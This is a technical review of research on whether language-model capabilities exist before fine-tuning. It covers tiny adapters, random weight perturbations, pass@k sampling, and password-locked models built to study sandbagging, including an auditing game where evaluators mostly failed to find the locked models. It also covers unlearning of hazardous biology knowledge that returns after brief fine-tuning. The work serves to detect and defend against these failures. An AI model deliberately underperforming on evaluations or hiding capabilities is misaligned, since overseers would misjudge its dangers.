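Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K with an adapter of 13 numbers, or 208 bits, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 83% with an adapter of the same size. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model store the wording of the solutions, whether or not it matters, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, about whether the answer was correct. The reinforcement learning run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits.

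It is less clear how much the 13 numbers added, because Morris and colleagues give the model's score without them as 76% in one place and 88.2%, taken from another group's evaluation, in another. The gain is therefore either 15 points or about 4. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion weights instead raised it to 55.2%.

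An adapter of 208 bits is too small to contain the answers to the test problems or a method for solving them. (Vergara-Browne and colleagues would also count the script that applies it, which would add a few thousand bits.) Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. The result also depends on the starting model, which had already been post-trained. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers for the same score, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

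With larger adapters, it is less clear whether the pretrained model already had the skill. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, Gröger and colleagues' constant vectors averaged 74.6%, against 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% with no adaptation. But the vectors also learned a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of word pairs as well as LoRA did, and pretraining could not have contained either. The vectors take up about 80 kilobytes for a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is enough to store such a table, and the pretrained model supplied only the ability to use it.

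### Random changes to pretrained weights

Gan and Isola adapted models without any gradients. Their method, RandOpt, is a form of guess and check:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the pretrained model and add small random numbers to all the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on 200 training problems.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Give each new problem to all 50 and take the most common answer.

In most of their tests, this method matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, at equal training compute. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen2.5 3B Instruct from 79.8% to 87.1%, while GRPO reached 83.2%. GRPO did better at classifying chemical reactions, scoring 49.7% to this method's 42.3%.

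The comparison favours RandOpt because it generated 50 answers to every new problem, while the models trained by PPO and GRPO generated one. Those models also improve when they vote over several answers. But voting does not explain the whole gain. Gan and Isola trained a single copy of Qwen2.5 3B on answers from the best 50, and it scored 84.3% by itself.

Gan and Isola define solution density as the share of random changes that raise a model's score by at least a chosen margin. In the Qwen2.5 family, density grew steadily with model size. The share of changes that left the GSM8K score at least as high as before rose from 0% with 0.5 billion weights to 64% with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. These shares include changes that made no difference, so the growth could partly mean that larger models tolerate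 noise better. However, density also grew when Gan and Isola counted only changes that raised accuracy by at least five points.

Much of the improvement came from formatting. The GSM8K checker accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker. In a run with 3,000 random changes, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. About 60% of the newly accepted answers were therefore format corrections. A large part of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

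### Four hundred bits

RandOpt makes it easy to convert between the measures. If a computer generates the 5,000 random changes from numbered seeds, the adapted system is fully described by the pretrained weights, a short script and the list of the 50 chosen seeds. The list takes

log2( number of ways to choose 50 out of 5,000 ) ≈ 400 bits

Naming one seed takes about 12.3 bits, so naming 50 separately would take about 614. Their order does not matter, which saves 214 bits.

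*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) gives the search cost as the number of random changes times the number of scoring problems, which here is one million generated answers. After the search, each new question requires 50 generated answers. Description length doesn't include these 50 answers either.

All four measures put the improved score close to the pretrained weights. RandOpt keeps the best 1% of its random changes, so each one takes about 100 draws to find and about 7 bits to specify. The gradient distance is also short, since GRPO produced similar gains in 200 steps. This does not hold for an untrained network, where RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero at every model size.

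### Whether the random changes find specialists

Gan and Isola also found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others. They concluded that specialised models surround the pretrained one, and that random sampling finds them. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), but they doubt this explanation.

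They kept the weights fixed and changed only the model's final scores for the possible next tokens. Each version of the model got its own list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, and added it to the scores at every step of every answer. Selection and voting worked as before. With 5,000 draws, the results were statistically indistinguishable from RandOpt's on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, better on three and worse on three.

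On strong models, even selection was often unnecessary. Olmo3 7B Instruct scored 63.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Voting over 50 ordinary sampled answers raised its score to 77.7%, compared with 74.7% for random weight changes with 1,000 draws. Weaker models did need selection. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown, voting alone reached at most 34.3%, while random weight changes reached 37.4%.

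Their result weakens the claim about specialists but strengthens the claim of pre-existence. If a model improves when only its final scores change, everything its layers compute was available beforehand. The result also means that solution density may largely measure how often a small random change happens to produce a different, correct answer. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights and do not rule out useful structure around the weights of larger ones.

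Gan and Isola think it unlikely that the models had been deliberately underperforming, because random changes also improved the Olmo3 base model, whose training data and methods are public. Capabilities that someone has hidden on purpose are a separate case.

### Short descriptions that random search misses

The measures disagree again when an adaptation is short but hard to find by chance. With arithmetic coding, the model assigns probability 2^−650 to a prompt that compresses to 650 bits, so sampling from the model would produce that exact prompt about once in 10^196 attempts. Other prompts may work equally well, so the chance of finding a useful one may be higher, but nobody has measured it.

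The 13 numbers in Morris and colleagues' adapter have 2^208, or about 4 × 10^62, possible settings. Reinforcement learning found a good setting using 90,000 attempts at problems. Many settings probably work, so blind search might need far fewer than 2^208 tries, but the adapter's length alone guarantees success only after every setting has been tried.

Gröger and colleagues compared nine behaviours whose descriptions have the same length, such as answering in a given language or repeating the input. Each needs one constant vector per layer. They measured how far they could stretch or rotate a trained vector before it lost half its effect. They then tried 300 random weight changes at each of several sizes, kept the best 20, and tested them on new inputs. Random search never found a change that helped in the quarter of cases with the narrowest range of working vectors, but it succeeded 17%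 of the time in the quarter with the widest range. The vectors have the same length in both groups, so the difference in probability must come from how many other vectors would also work.

### Repeated sampling as evidence

Repeated sampling tests for pre-existence without changing the model at all. The usual score, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a single sample solves a problem with probability p, then k samples solve it with probability

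1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. For a searcher who can check answers, pass@k therefore measures whether a problem's search cost is within k samples.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, varying the number of attempts allowed at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score with one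 attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions that the base model already samples more likely, and makes some rare solutions rarer. The base model also gave high probability to solutions that the reinforcement-trained model wrote, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a model on solutions from a stronger one raised pass@k at every k they tested.

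With a large enough k, pass@k becomes as uninformative as the claim that random bits contain a file. Yue and colleagues note that even choosing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would produce a particular 500-token solution once in 10^2,500 attempts on average.

A realistic k can also mislead. Yue and colleagues used AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Writing down one of these answers takes about 10 bits, and so does pointing to the right sample among 1,024. A correct answer somewhere among 1,024 samples is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. The reasoning in the samples is better evidence because it is much too long to be right by luck. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model solved, and found at least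 one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear case. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, including some from a benchmark not used in training. Other problems stopped being solvable as training went on, so the overall score could fall even while the model gained new solutions. The paper attributes the losses to training for too long.

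A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training then raises its success rate to one in 50, the problem seems to go from unsolvable to solvable, although the model could already solve it. The same results can be described as training adding the solution or making it more frequent, depending on how rare a solution must be to count as missing.

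Probability provides no natural threshold for deciding whether a model already has a skill. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, states that this kind of training cannot reach outputs that initially have zero probability. Language models normally give every token some probability, however small, so this limit excludes almost nothing. The practical limit comes from the number of samples. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are the same and the model has nothing to learn from. With eight attempts per problem and a success rate of one in 1,000, at least one attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time.

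A better training method can move this practical limit, as AdaBack did on the 16-bit parity task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing the order of training problems can have a similar effect. Standard training can also make rare solutions disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that standard training helps when a model's most common answer is right and harms when the right answer is present but rare. It recommends measuring separately whether training preserves rare solutions, makes common ones more reliable or discovers new ones.

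Studies of the models' internal states also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that seemed to play no part in reasoning early in reinforcement learning but did by the end, and concluded that training built them from scratch. However, these features may already have existed in some other role. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final output distribution but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

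Model size may explain part of the disagreement. *LUMOS* (2026) found that reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was much smaller at 32 billion weights than at 7 billion, and inferred that reinforcement learning builds reasoning in small models but mainly makes sampling more efficient in large ones. That would fit with solution density increasing with model size, although the gap could also have narrowed because supervised fine-tuning works better in larger models.

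## Capabilities hidden behind a password

Researchers sometimes hide a capability in a language model to find out whether an evaluator could detect it. They train the model to answer well when the prompt contains a password, which is a particular string, and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone who has the password can confirm that this password-locked model already has the capability, so its presence is not in dispute. An evaluator without the password has to elicit the capability some other way.

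These tests address the risk of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. *Password-locked models*, an online essay, proposed them as a stress test. It predicted that prompting would miss the hidden capability, reinforcement learning would sometimes miss it, and fine-tuning on good demonstrations would find it.

Suppose the password is eight random lowercase letters. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, such strings, so stating the password takes about 38 bits. By description length, the capability is very close. The prompt that taught Olmo3 32B to answer arithmetic problems properly was 17 times as long. But guessing the password at random takes about 104 billion guesses on average, and each guess requires at least one query to the model. At 1,000 guesses per second, this takes more than three years.

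Fine-tuning removes the need to find the password, because it changes the weights so that good answers no longer depend on it. In some experiments, a few training steps are enough.

### The first systematic test

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of this. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical prompts for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt gets good answers. A prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not a reasonable test of translation, because it supplies the capability. A description-length measure handles this by counting the dictionary's bits.

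The main experiments used pretrained models with 7 billion weights and four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers trained each model to give strong answers when the password, an ordinary English sentence, appeared before and after the problem, and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. The training data also paired wrong passwords with weak answers, so a nearly correct guess should not unlock the strong ones.

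Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, using correct answers from GPT-4 or the data sets. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, and they suggest this is because its one-letter answers are less informative and easier to memorise.

The small size of MMLU answers also helps show that the training did not supply the knowledge. Each answer is a choice among four options and carries at most two bits, so the 512 training answers carry at most 1,024 bits. The answers to the roughly 3,000 test questions would take about 6,000 bits.

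Good demonstrations were not always enough. On the program critiques, a model trained on reference critiques stayed well below its score with the password, no matter how many it saw. Training on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it up to that score.

Training on demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. In mathematics, 512 examples from one subject or difficulty level worked as well as examples from all of them, while on MMLU the results varied by subject. Unlocking also spread when each area had its own password. Knowing one password does not shorten the description of another, so the passwords are separate by description length, but a single training run could unlock several areas.

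A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove by fine-tuning. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four digits, with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked after training, but still not many. The other models may also be easy to unlock because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained them specifically to do the task well when given the password. A capability that hasn't been trained this way may be harder to bring out.

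### The Elicitation Game and later comparisons

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on locked models, including prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning brought out hidden multiple-choice performance but steering failed. On code generation only fine-tuning worked, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

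Le and colleagues thought that the failure of steering might depend on how the internal state is edited. They subtracted the model's average state when it answers badly from its average state when it answers well, and used the difference as a direction. They then set the state's coordinate along that direction to the value it has when the model answers well, instead of adding a vector. They call this reference-grafting, and tested it on grade-school science questions at five layers of eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The table shows what share of the gap between the locked score and the password score each method recovered.

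| Method | Lowest of eleven models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% | 103% |
| Setting the coordinates to their "good" values | 94% | 101% |
| Setting the coordinates to zero | 6% | 101% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% | 3% |
| Editing along a random direction | 0% | 1% |

The failure of noise is surprising because *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that noise could raise the scores of models prompted or fine-tuned to underperform. The failure also suggests that few random changes to a locked model's weights unlock the capability, whereas random changes did improve ordinary pretrained models in Gan and Isola's experiments. The capability therefore looks distant by this kind of prior probability, though nobody has measured how rare the useful changes are.

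Le and colleagues measured one small model's accuracy as the coordinate moved from its locked value to its unlocked value. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the coordinate had moved about 61% of the way, then rose sharply. An evaluator who moved it halfway would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model lacked the capability.

For Llama 3 8B, five directions of 4,096 numbers each take about 41 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, more than 8,000 times the length of the eight-letter password. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of examples to find the directions, but they recorded the "good" examples by giving the model its password. When they built the reference without the password, the edit recovered only about 28% of the gap. Their method therefore needs some way of getting the model to behave well a few times, though it doesn't need correct answers.

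The best method can also change with the evaluator's data. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, using only demonstrations from MMLU. The models scored 57.8% and 51.4% with five examples in the prompt, but 28.2% and 17.8% after all their weights were fine-tuned on a small set of examples. According to Le and colleagues, the locks on these models hide hazardous knowledge, so the MMLU questions were probably a poor match for the hidden capability.

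The order reversed on a more resistant version of one of these models, where full fine-tuning reached 58.4% and five examples in the prompt reached 26.8%. An evaluator who tried only one of the two methods would have badly underestimated one of the two models.

### Telling teaching from revealing

A higher score after fine-tuning could also mean that the training taught the task. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would not have produced by itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes using description length to distinguish teaching from elicitation. The direct way to distinguish them in an experiment is to give a control model the same fine-tuning.

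Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) provide figures for such a comparison in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They locked Qwen 3.6 35B so that it would not report certain security flaws in code. The smaller Qwen 3 8B rarely finds these flaws, so it can serve as an approximate control. The table shows the share of hard flaws that each model reported.

| Treatment | Locked model | Same model before locking | Weaker control |
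|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.7% | 71.2% | 7.8% |
| One solved example in the prompt | 13.7% | 81.0% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 3.3% | 75.2% | 12.4% |
| Ten rounds of questions from the weaker model | 39.2% | 76.5% | 19.6% |
| 64 training steps on unrelated chat | 31.4% | 32.0% | 9.2% |
| 16 training steps on chat in pirate style | 41.8% | 29.4% | 13.1% |
| Two training steps on the weaker model's answers | 61.4% | 23.5% | 11.1% |

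One solved example raised the locked model's score from 0.7% to 13.7%, but the control gained more from the same example, so the rise is no evidence that the locked model had the capability.

The last row is much stronger evidence. The weaker model's answers to these hard problems were mostly wrong, yet two steps of training on them raised the locked model's score to 61.4% and left the control at 11.1%. The locked model could not have learned much about finding flaws from these answers, so the skill must have been in its weights already. The control has a different size and design, but this is unlikely to account for a difference of 50 points. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect when training on a weak model's answers slightly improved accuracy on two of their four tasks.

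Training can also damage the skill it is supposed to reveal. After 64 steps on unrelated chat, the locked model scored 31.4% and its unlocked original scored 32.0%. This suggests that the training had removed the lock, but also more than half of each model's ability to report hard flaws. An evaluator who saw only the 31.4% would underestimate what the locked model could do.

### An audit without the password

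In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) put evaluators in a more realistic position. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of them password-locked. Another team had to identify the locked models without knowing how the first team had made them. One locked model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, while the other, Oak, did so only on security challenges that required tools.

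With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the evaluators classified one of the five models correctly. They mostly compared how different prompts affected the scores, and concluded that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. In the next phase they could fine-tune the models, and they classified Cedar correctly, but they still got only two of the five right, partly because they ran out of time to train models on the tool tasks.

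Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored both locked models on that task, although the researchers established this for Oak only after the game. The method was less reliable for detecting locks, because models without a lock also improved. One of them gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the weak reference model gained 10 points on reasoning problems. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration taught models a sequence of moves they could repeat to win.

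One demonstration raised Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points came from something besides removing the lock, and the evaluators could not have known this without the password. All 35 points matter for judging how dangerous the model could become, but only the 13 support a claim that the developer had hidden something.

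### When correct answers or a checker are missing

A correct demonstration is easy to get for a school-level problem, but much harder to get for a task that no available person or model can do. An evaluator may then have only inferior demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. The result was therefore a lower bound on the capability, and possibly a very loose one.

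Correct demonstrations from a different task may or may not help. One demonstration on a science question raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points, but demonstrations from other tasks had almost no effect on Oak, whose lock was narrower.

If the evaluator can recognise a good answer but not write one, reinforcement learning is the natural alternative. Greenblatt and colleagues tried a simple version called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model answered 640 problems, and they fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques when the locked model was sometimes right. Expert iteration did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens.

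The number of samples matters a lot, as it does with ordinary pretrained models. If a locked model solves one problem in 1,000, a round of 640 answers has about a 47% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves one in a million, the chance is about 0.06%, and even 50 rounds raise it to only about 3%. Fine-tuning the model first on a few mediocre answers often helped, because it gave reinforcement learning more successes to build on. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning failed to restore the capabilities of some locked models, but supervised fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored them.

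A poor checker can make an elicitation method look better than it is. Le and colleagues tested their edit on a more resistant model from *The Elicitation Game*. The edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but only 35% when they let the model write freely and counted only coherent text, which anyone using the capability would need.

An evaluator with neither demonstrations nor a checker has to train on tasks that can be verified and hope that the effect carries over, which it did not in the case of Oak.

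### The cost an evaluator should measure

The useful quantity for an evaluator is the cost of the best method that the evaluator can actually run:

E(B | θ) = the smallest S(B | θ; M, V) over all methods M possible with the evaluator's access and data, using the evaluator's checker V

S is the search cost from the beginning of the report, and it should include the effort of obtaining demonstrations. For Cedar, E is roughly the effort of obtaining one good demonstration and doing a short fine-tuning run. Without training access, E is much higher, and 160 person-hours were not enough. Gradient distance is one of the quantities to compare, and it is often, but not always, the smallest. On the two less resistant Mistral models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested, five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning all the weights.

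The argument for using the shortest description instead is that it does not depend on who is searching. The password works whether or not the evaluator can find it, and if it leaks, anyone can use the capability with a single prompt. On this view, a high search cost reflects only the evaluator's ignorance of the password.

The objection is right about people who have the password, but description length is a bad guide for everybody else. Lengthening the password from eight letters to 40 adds only 150 bits to the description but multiplies the number of guesses by about 10^45. Neither number is much help in predicting the results of fine-tuning, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that changing the password made very little difference to elicitation. An evaluator who doesn't know the password also cannot measure the shortest description, because the shortest program they have found may be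 a training script and a demonstration, which is far longer.

It is better to treat having the password as a form of access. A person who has it can type it in, so for them E is the effort of a single prompt. A developer who suspects that others might have the password should therefore treat an evaluator's failure to find a capability as evidence about that evaluator's methods and budget, not as proof that the capability is absent.

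The same reasoning applies to models whose weights anyone can download, since the evaluator then needs at least as much access and data as a capable attacker has. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran fine-tuning experiments to test whether a malicious user could push the model past its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations.

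## Removed knowledge that returns after further training

A password lock hides a capability that the model still has. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights may want to remove dangerous knowledge altogether. Unlearning trains the finished model to stop showing that knowledge. Distillation goes further by training a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The most thorough option is to filter the pretraining data so that the model never sees the relevant text.

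All of these can produce a model that does no better than chance on questions about the topic. They differ in gradient distance, the amount of further training needed to bring the knowledge back.

### What to compare relearning with

As with locked models, fast recovery means little without a control model, here one that never had the knowledge. Training it and the treated model on the same data with the same method gives a ratio:

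r = G(B | θ_control) / G(B | θ_treated)

G is gradient distance, as before. A ratio well above 1 suggests that something in the treated weights still helps.

Suppose a developer removes 100 people's birth years from a model, and an evaluator then fine-tunes it on all 100. After 30 steps, the model gets 90 right. A control model that has never seen these names also gets 90 right after 30 steps, because the fine-tuning data contain the answers. The ratio of the control's steps to the first model's steps is 1, so the fast relearning is no evidence that the birth years were still in the weights. If the control had needed 3,000 steps, the ratio would be 100.

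It is better to keep some answers out of the training data. If the evaluator trains both models on the answers for 80 of the people, then tests them on the other 20 with four options per question, the control can only guess and gets about five right. If the treated model gets 17 right, it must already have had most of those answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced this design because earlier tests of relearning speed had no reliable baseline. They also proposed a strict standard for removal, under which the mutual information between the answer and the weights after unlearning must be zero. For example, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the year been 1949.

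"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tests three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One raises the loss on the unwanted text, one trains on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disrupts the model's internal state when it reads such text. Each unlearned model was then retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had left the model's other abilities nearly intact.

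This rate is somewhat too high because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the retrained model has still recovered about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger also ran a control on invented birth years. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on the test questions after retraining on the other birth years, so the training questions did little to help it answer the test questions. When they taught a model these birth years by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and tests that use them can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

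The design works only for facts that are independent of each other. It cannot test whether a model has lost the ability to program, for example, because practising some programming tasks helps with others.

### Identical answers, different gradient distances

Even networks with identical outputs can differ in their gradient distance from a behaviour. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by two weights, a and b. The behaviour is to output the input unchanged. The output is always 0 if a = 0 and b = 1, and also if both weights are 0. In the first case, one gradient step of size 1 sets a to 1 and produces the behaviour. In the second, the gradient is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them.

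Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a similar difference in language models. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a control on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the control learned it.

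A randomly initialised network trained to copy the control's outputs learned Korean at about the same speed as the control. The result was the same when the removed skill was multiplication and division. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore come from something in its weights that its outputs no longer show, and that a new network trained only on the outputs does not acquire.

Developers usually have no such control to copy, so Lee and colleagues tried distilling unlearned models. This slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods tested, in some cases almost to the speed of a model trained on filtered data. The copy resisted relearning less well when the unlearned model was worse. In arithmetic, this happened with the RMU model, which still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems.

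Training a new network is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested a cheaper method, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then retrains it on its own earlier outputs:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. More damage slows relearning, but the repair then takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. On Gemma 2 2B, which Google had pretrained, UNDO lowered the MMLU score by about 5%. Lee and colleagues think this is because they repaired the model with very little data.

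### Unlearning and filtering in larger models

Many studies of removal use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the model's weights or internal states.

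The method that best balanced forgetting with general ability lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who tested only prompts would have concluded the knowledge was gone. For every method that kept the model useful, fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

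Che and colleagues had no control that had never learned the material, but 128 examples are unlikely to contain the answers to a test of more than 1,000 questions. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) give a rough idea of how a control would behave. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords to remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

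O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics did not change, but models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal processing of unwanted text, quickly regained their knowledge of those topics. The unrelated text can hardly have taught them this knowledge, so it must still have been in their weights.

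The ratio r also depends on how little of the removed knowledge the control has. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual tokens. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

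Each model was then fine-tuned on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. Either ratio could count as r, but 13 is the better estimate because document filtering leaves medical phrases in documents about other subjects, so the document-filtered model already knows some medicine.

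### Relearning more slowly than a model that never learned

A treated model can also relearn more slowly than its control. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on text from which they had filtered medical documents. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At about a billion weights, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model, while a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. This ratio grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million weights to 20 at a billion.

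Even so, the suppressed model may contain as much medical information as the filtered one. It trained on some of the removed documents, which the filtered model never saw, so its weights depend on them even if it learned only to predict them badly. By Deeb and Roger's strict standard, it could contain more.

Rosati and colleagues showed that rescaling some of a model's weights can easily change the ranking. The rescaling leaves every output the same but alters the steps that gradient descent takes. In tests on a very small version of BERT, an older language model, models that had unlearned a task took about 252 steps to relearn it, while a control that had never trained on the task took about 75. Rescaling one of the unlearned models cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

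| Treated model | Control | Control's cost divided by treated model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU (Rathi and Radford) | Document-filtered | 1.5 |
| Unlearned with RMU (Rathi and Radford) | Token-filtered | 13 |
| Suppressed during pretraining (Glarou and Jaggi) | Document-filtered | 0.05 |
| Unlearned BERT (Rosati and colleagues) | Never trained on the task | 0.3 |
| One unlearned BERT after rescaling (Rosati and colleagues) | Never trained on the task | 3 |

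A ratio above 1 is evidence of leftover knowledge only if the control has had the same chance to learn quickly. A fair test for the last row would also rescale the control. A ratio below 1 doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since rescaling didn't change the unlearned BERT's outputs.

The same kind of rescaling also changed how quickly the *Deep Ignorance* models learned. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned them on part of WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% on the training questions, the filtered model 58.5%, and the rescaled filtered model 69.3%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite way made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, although it still had all its knowledge.

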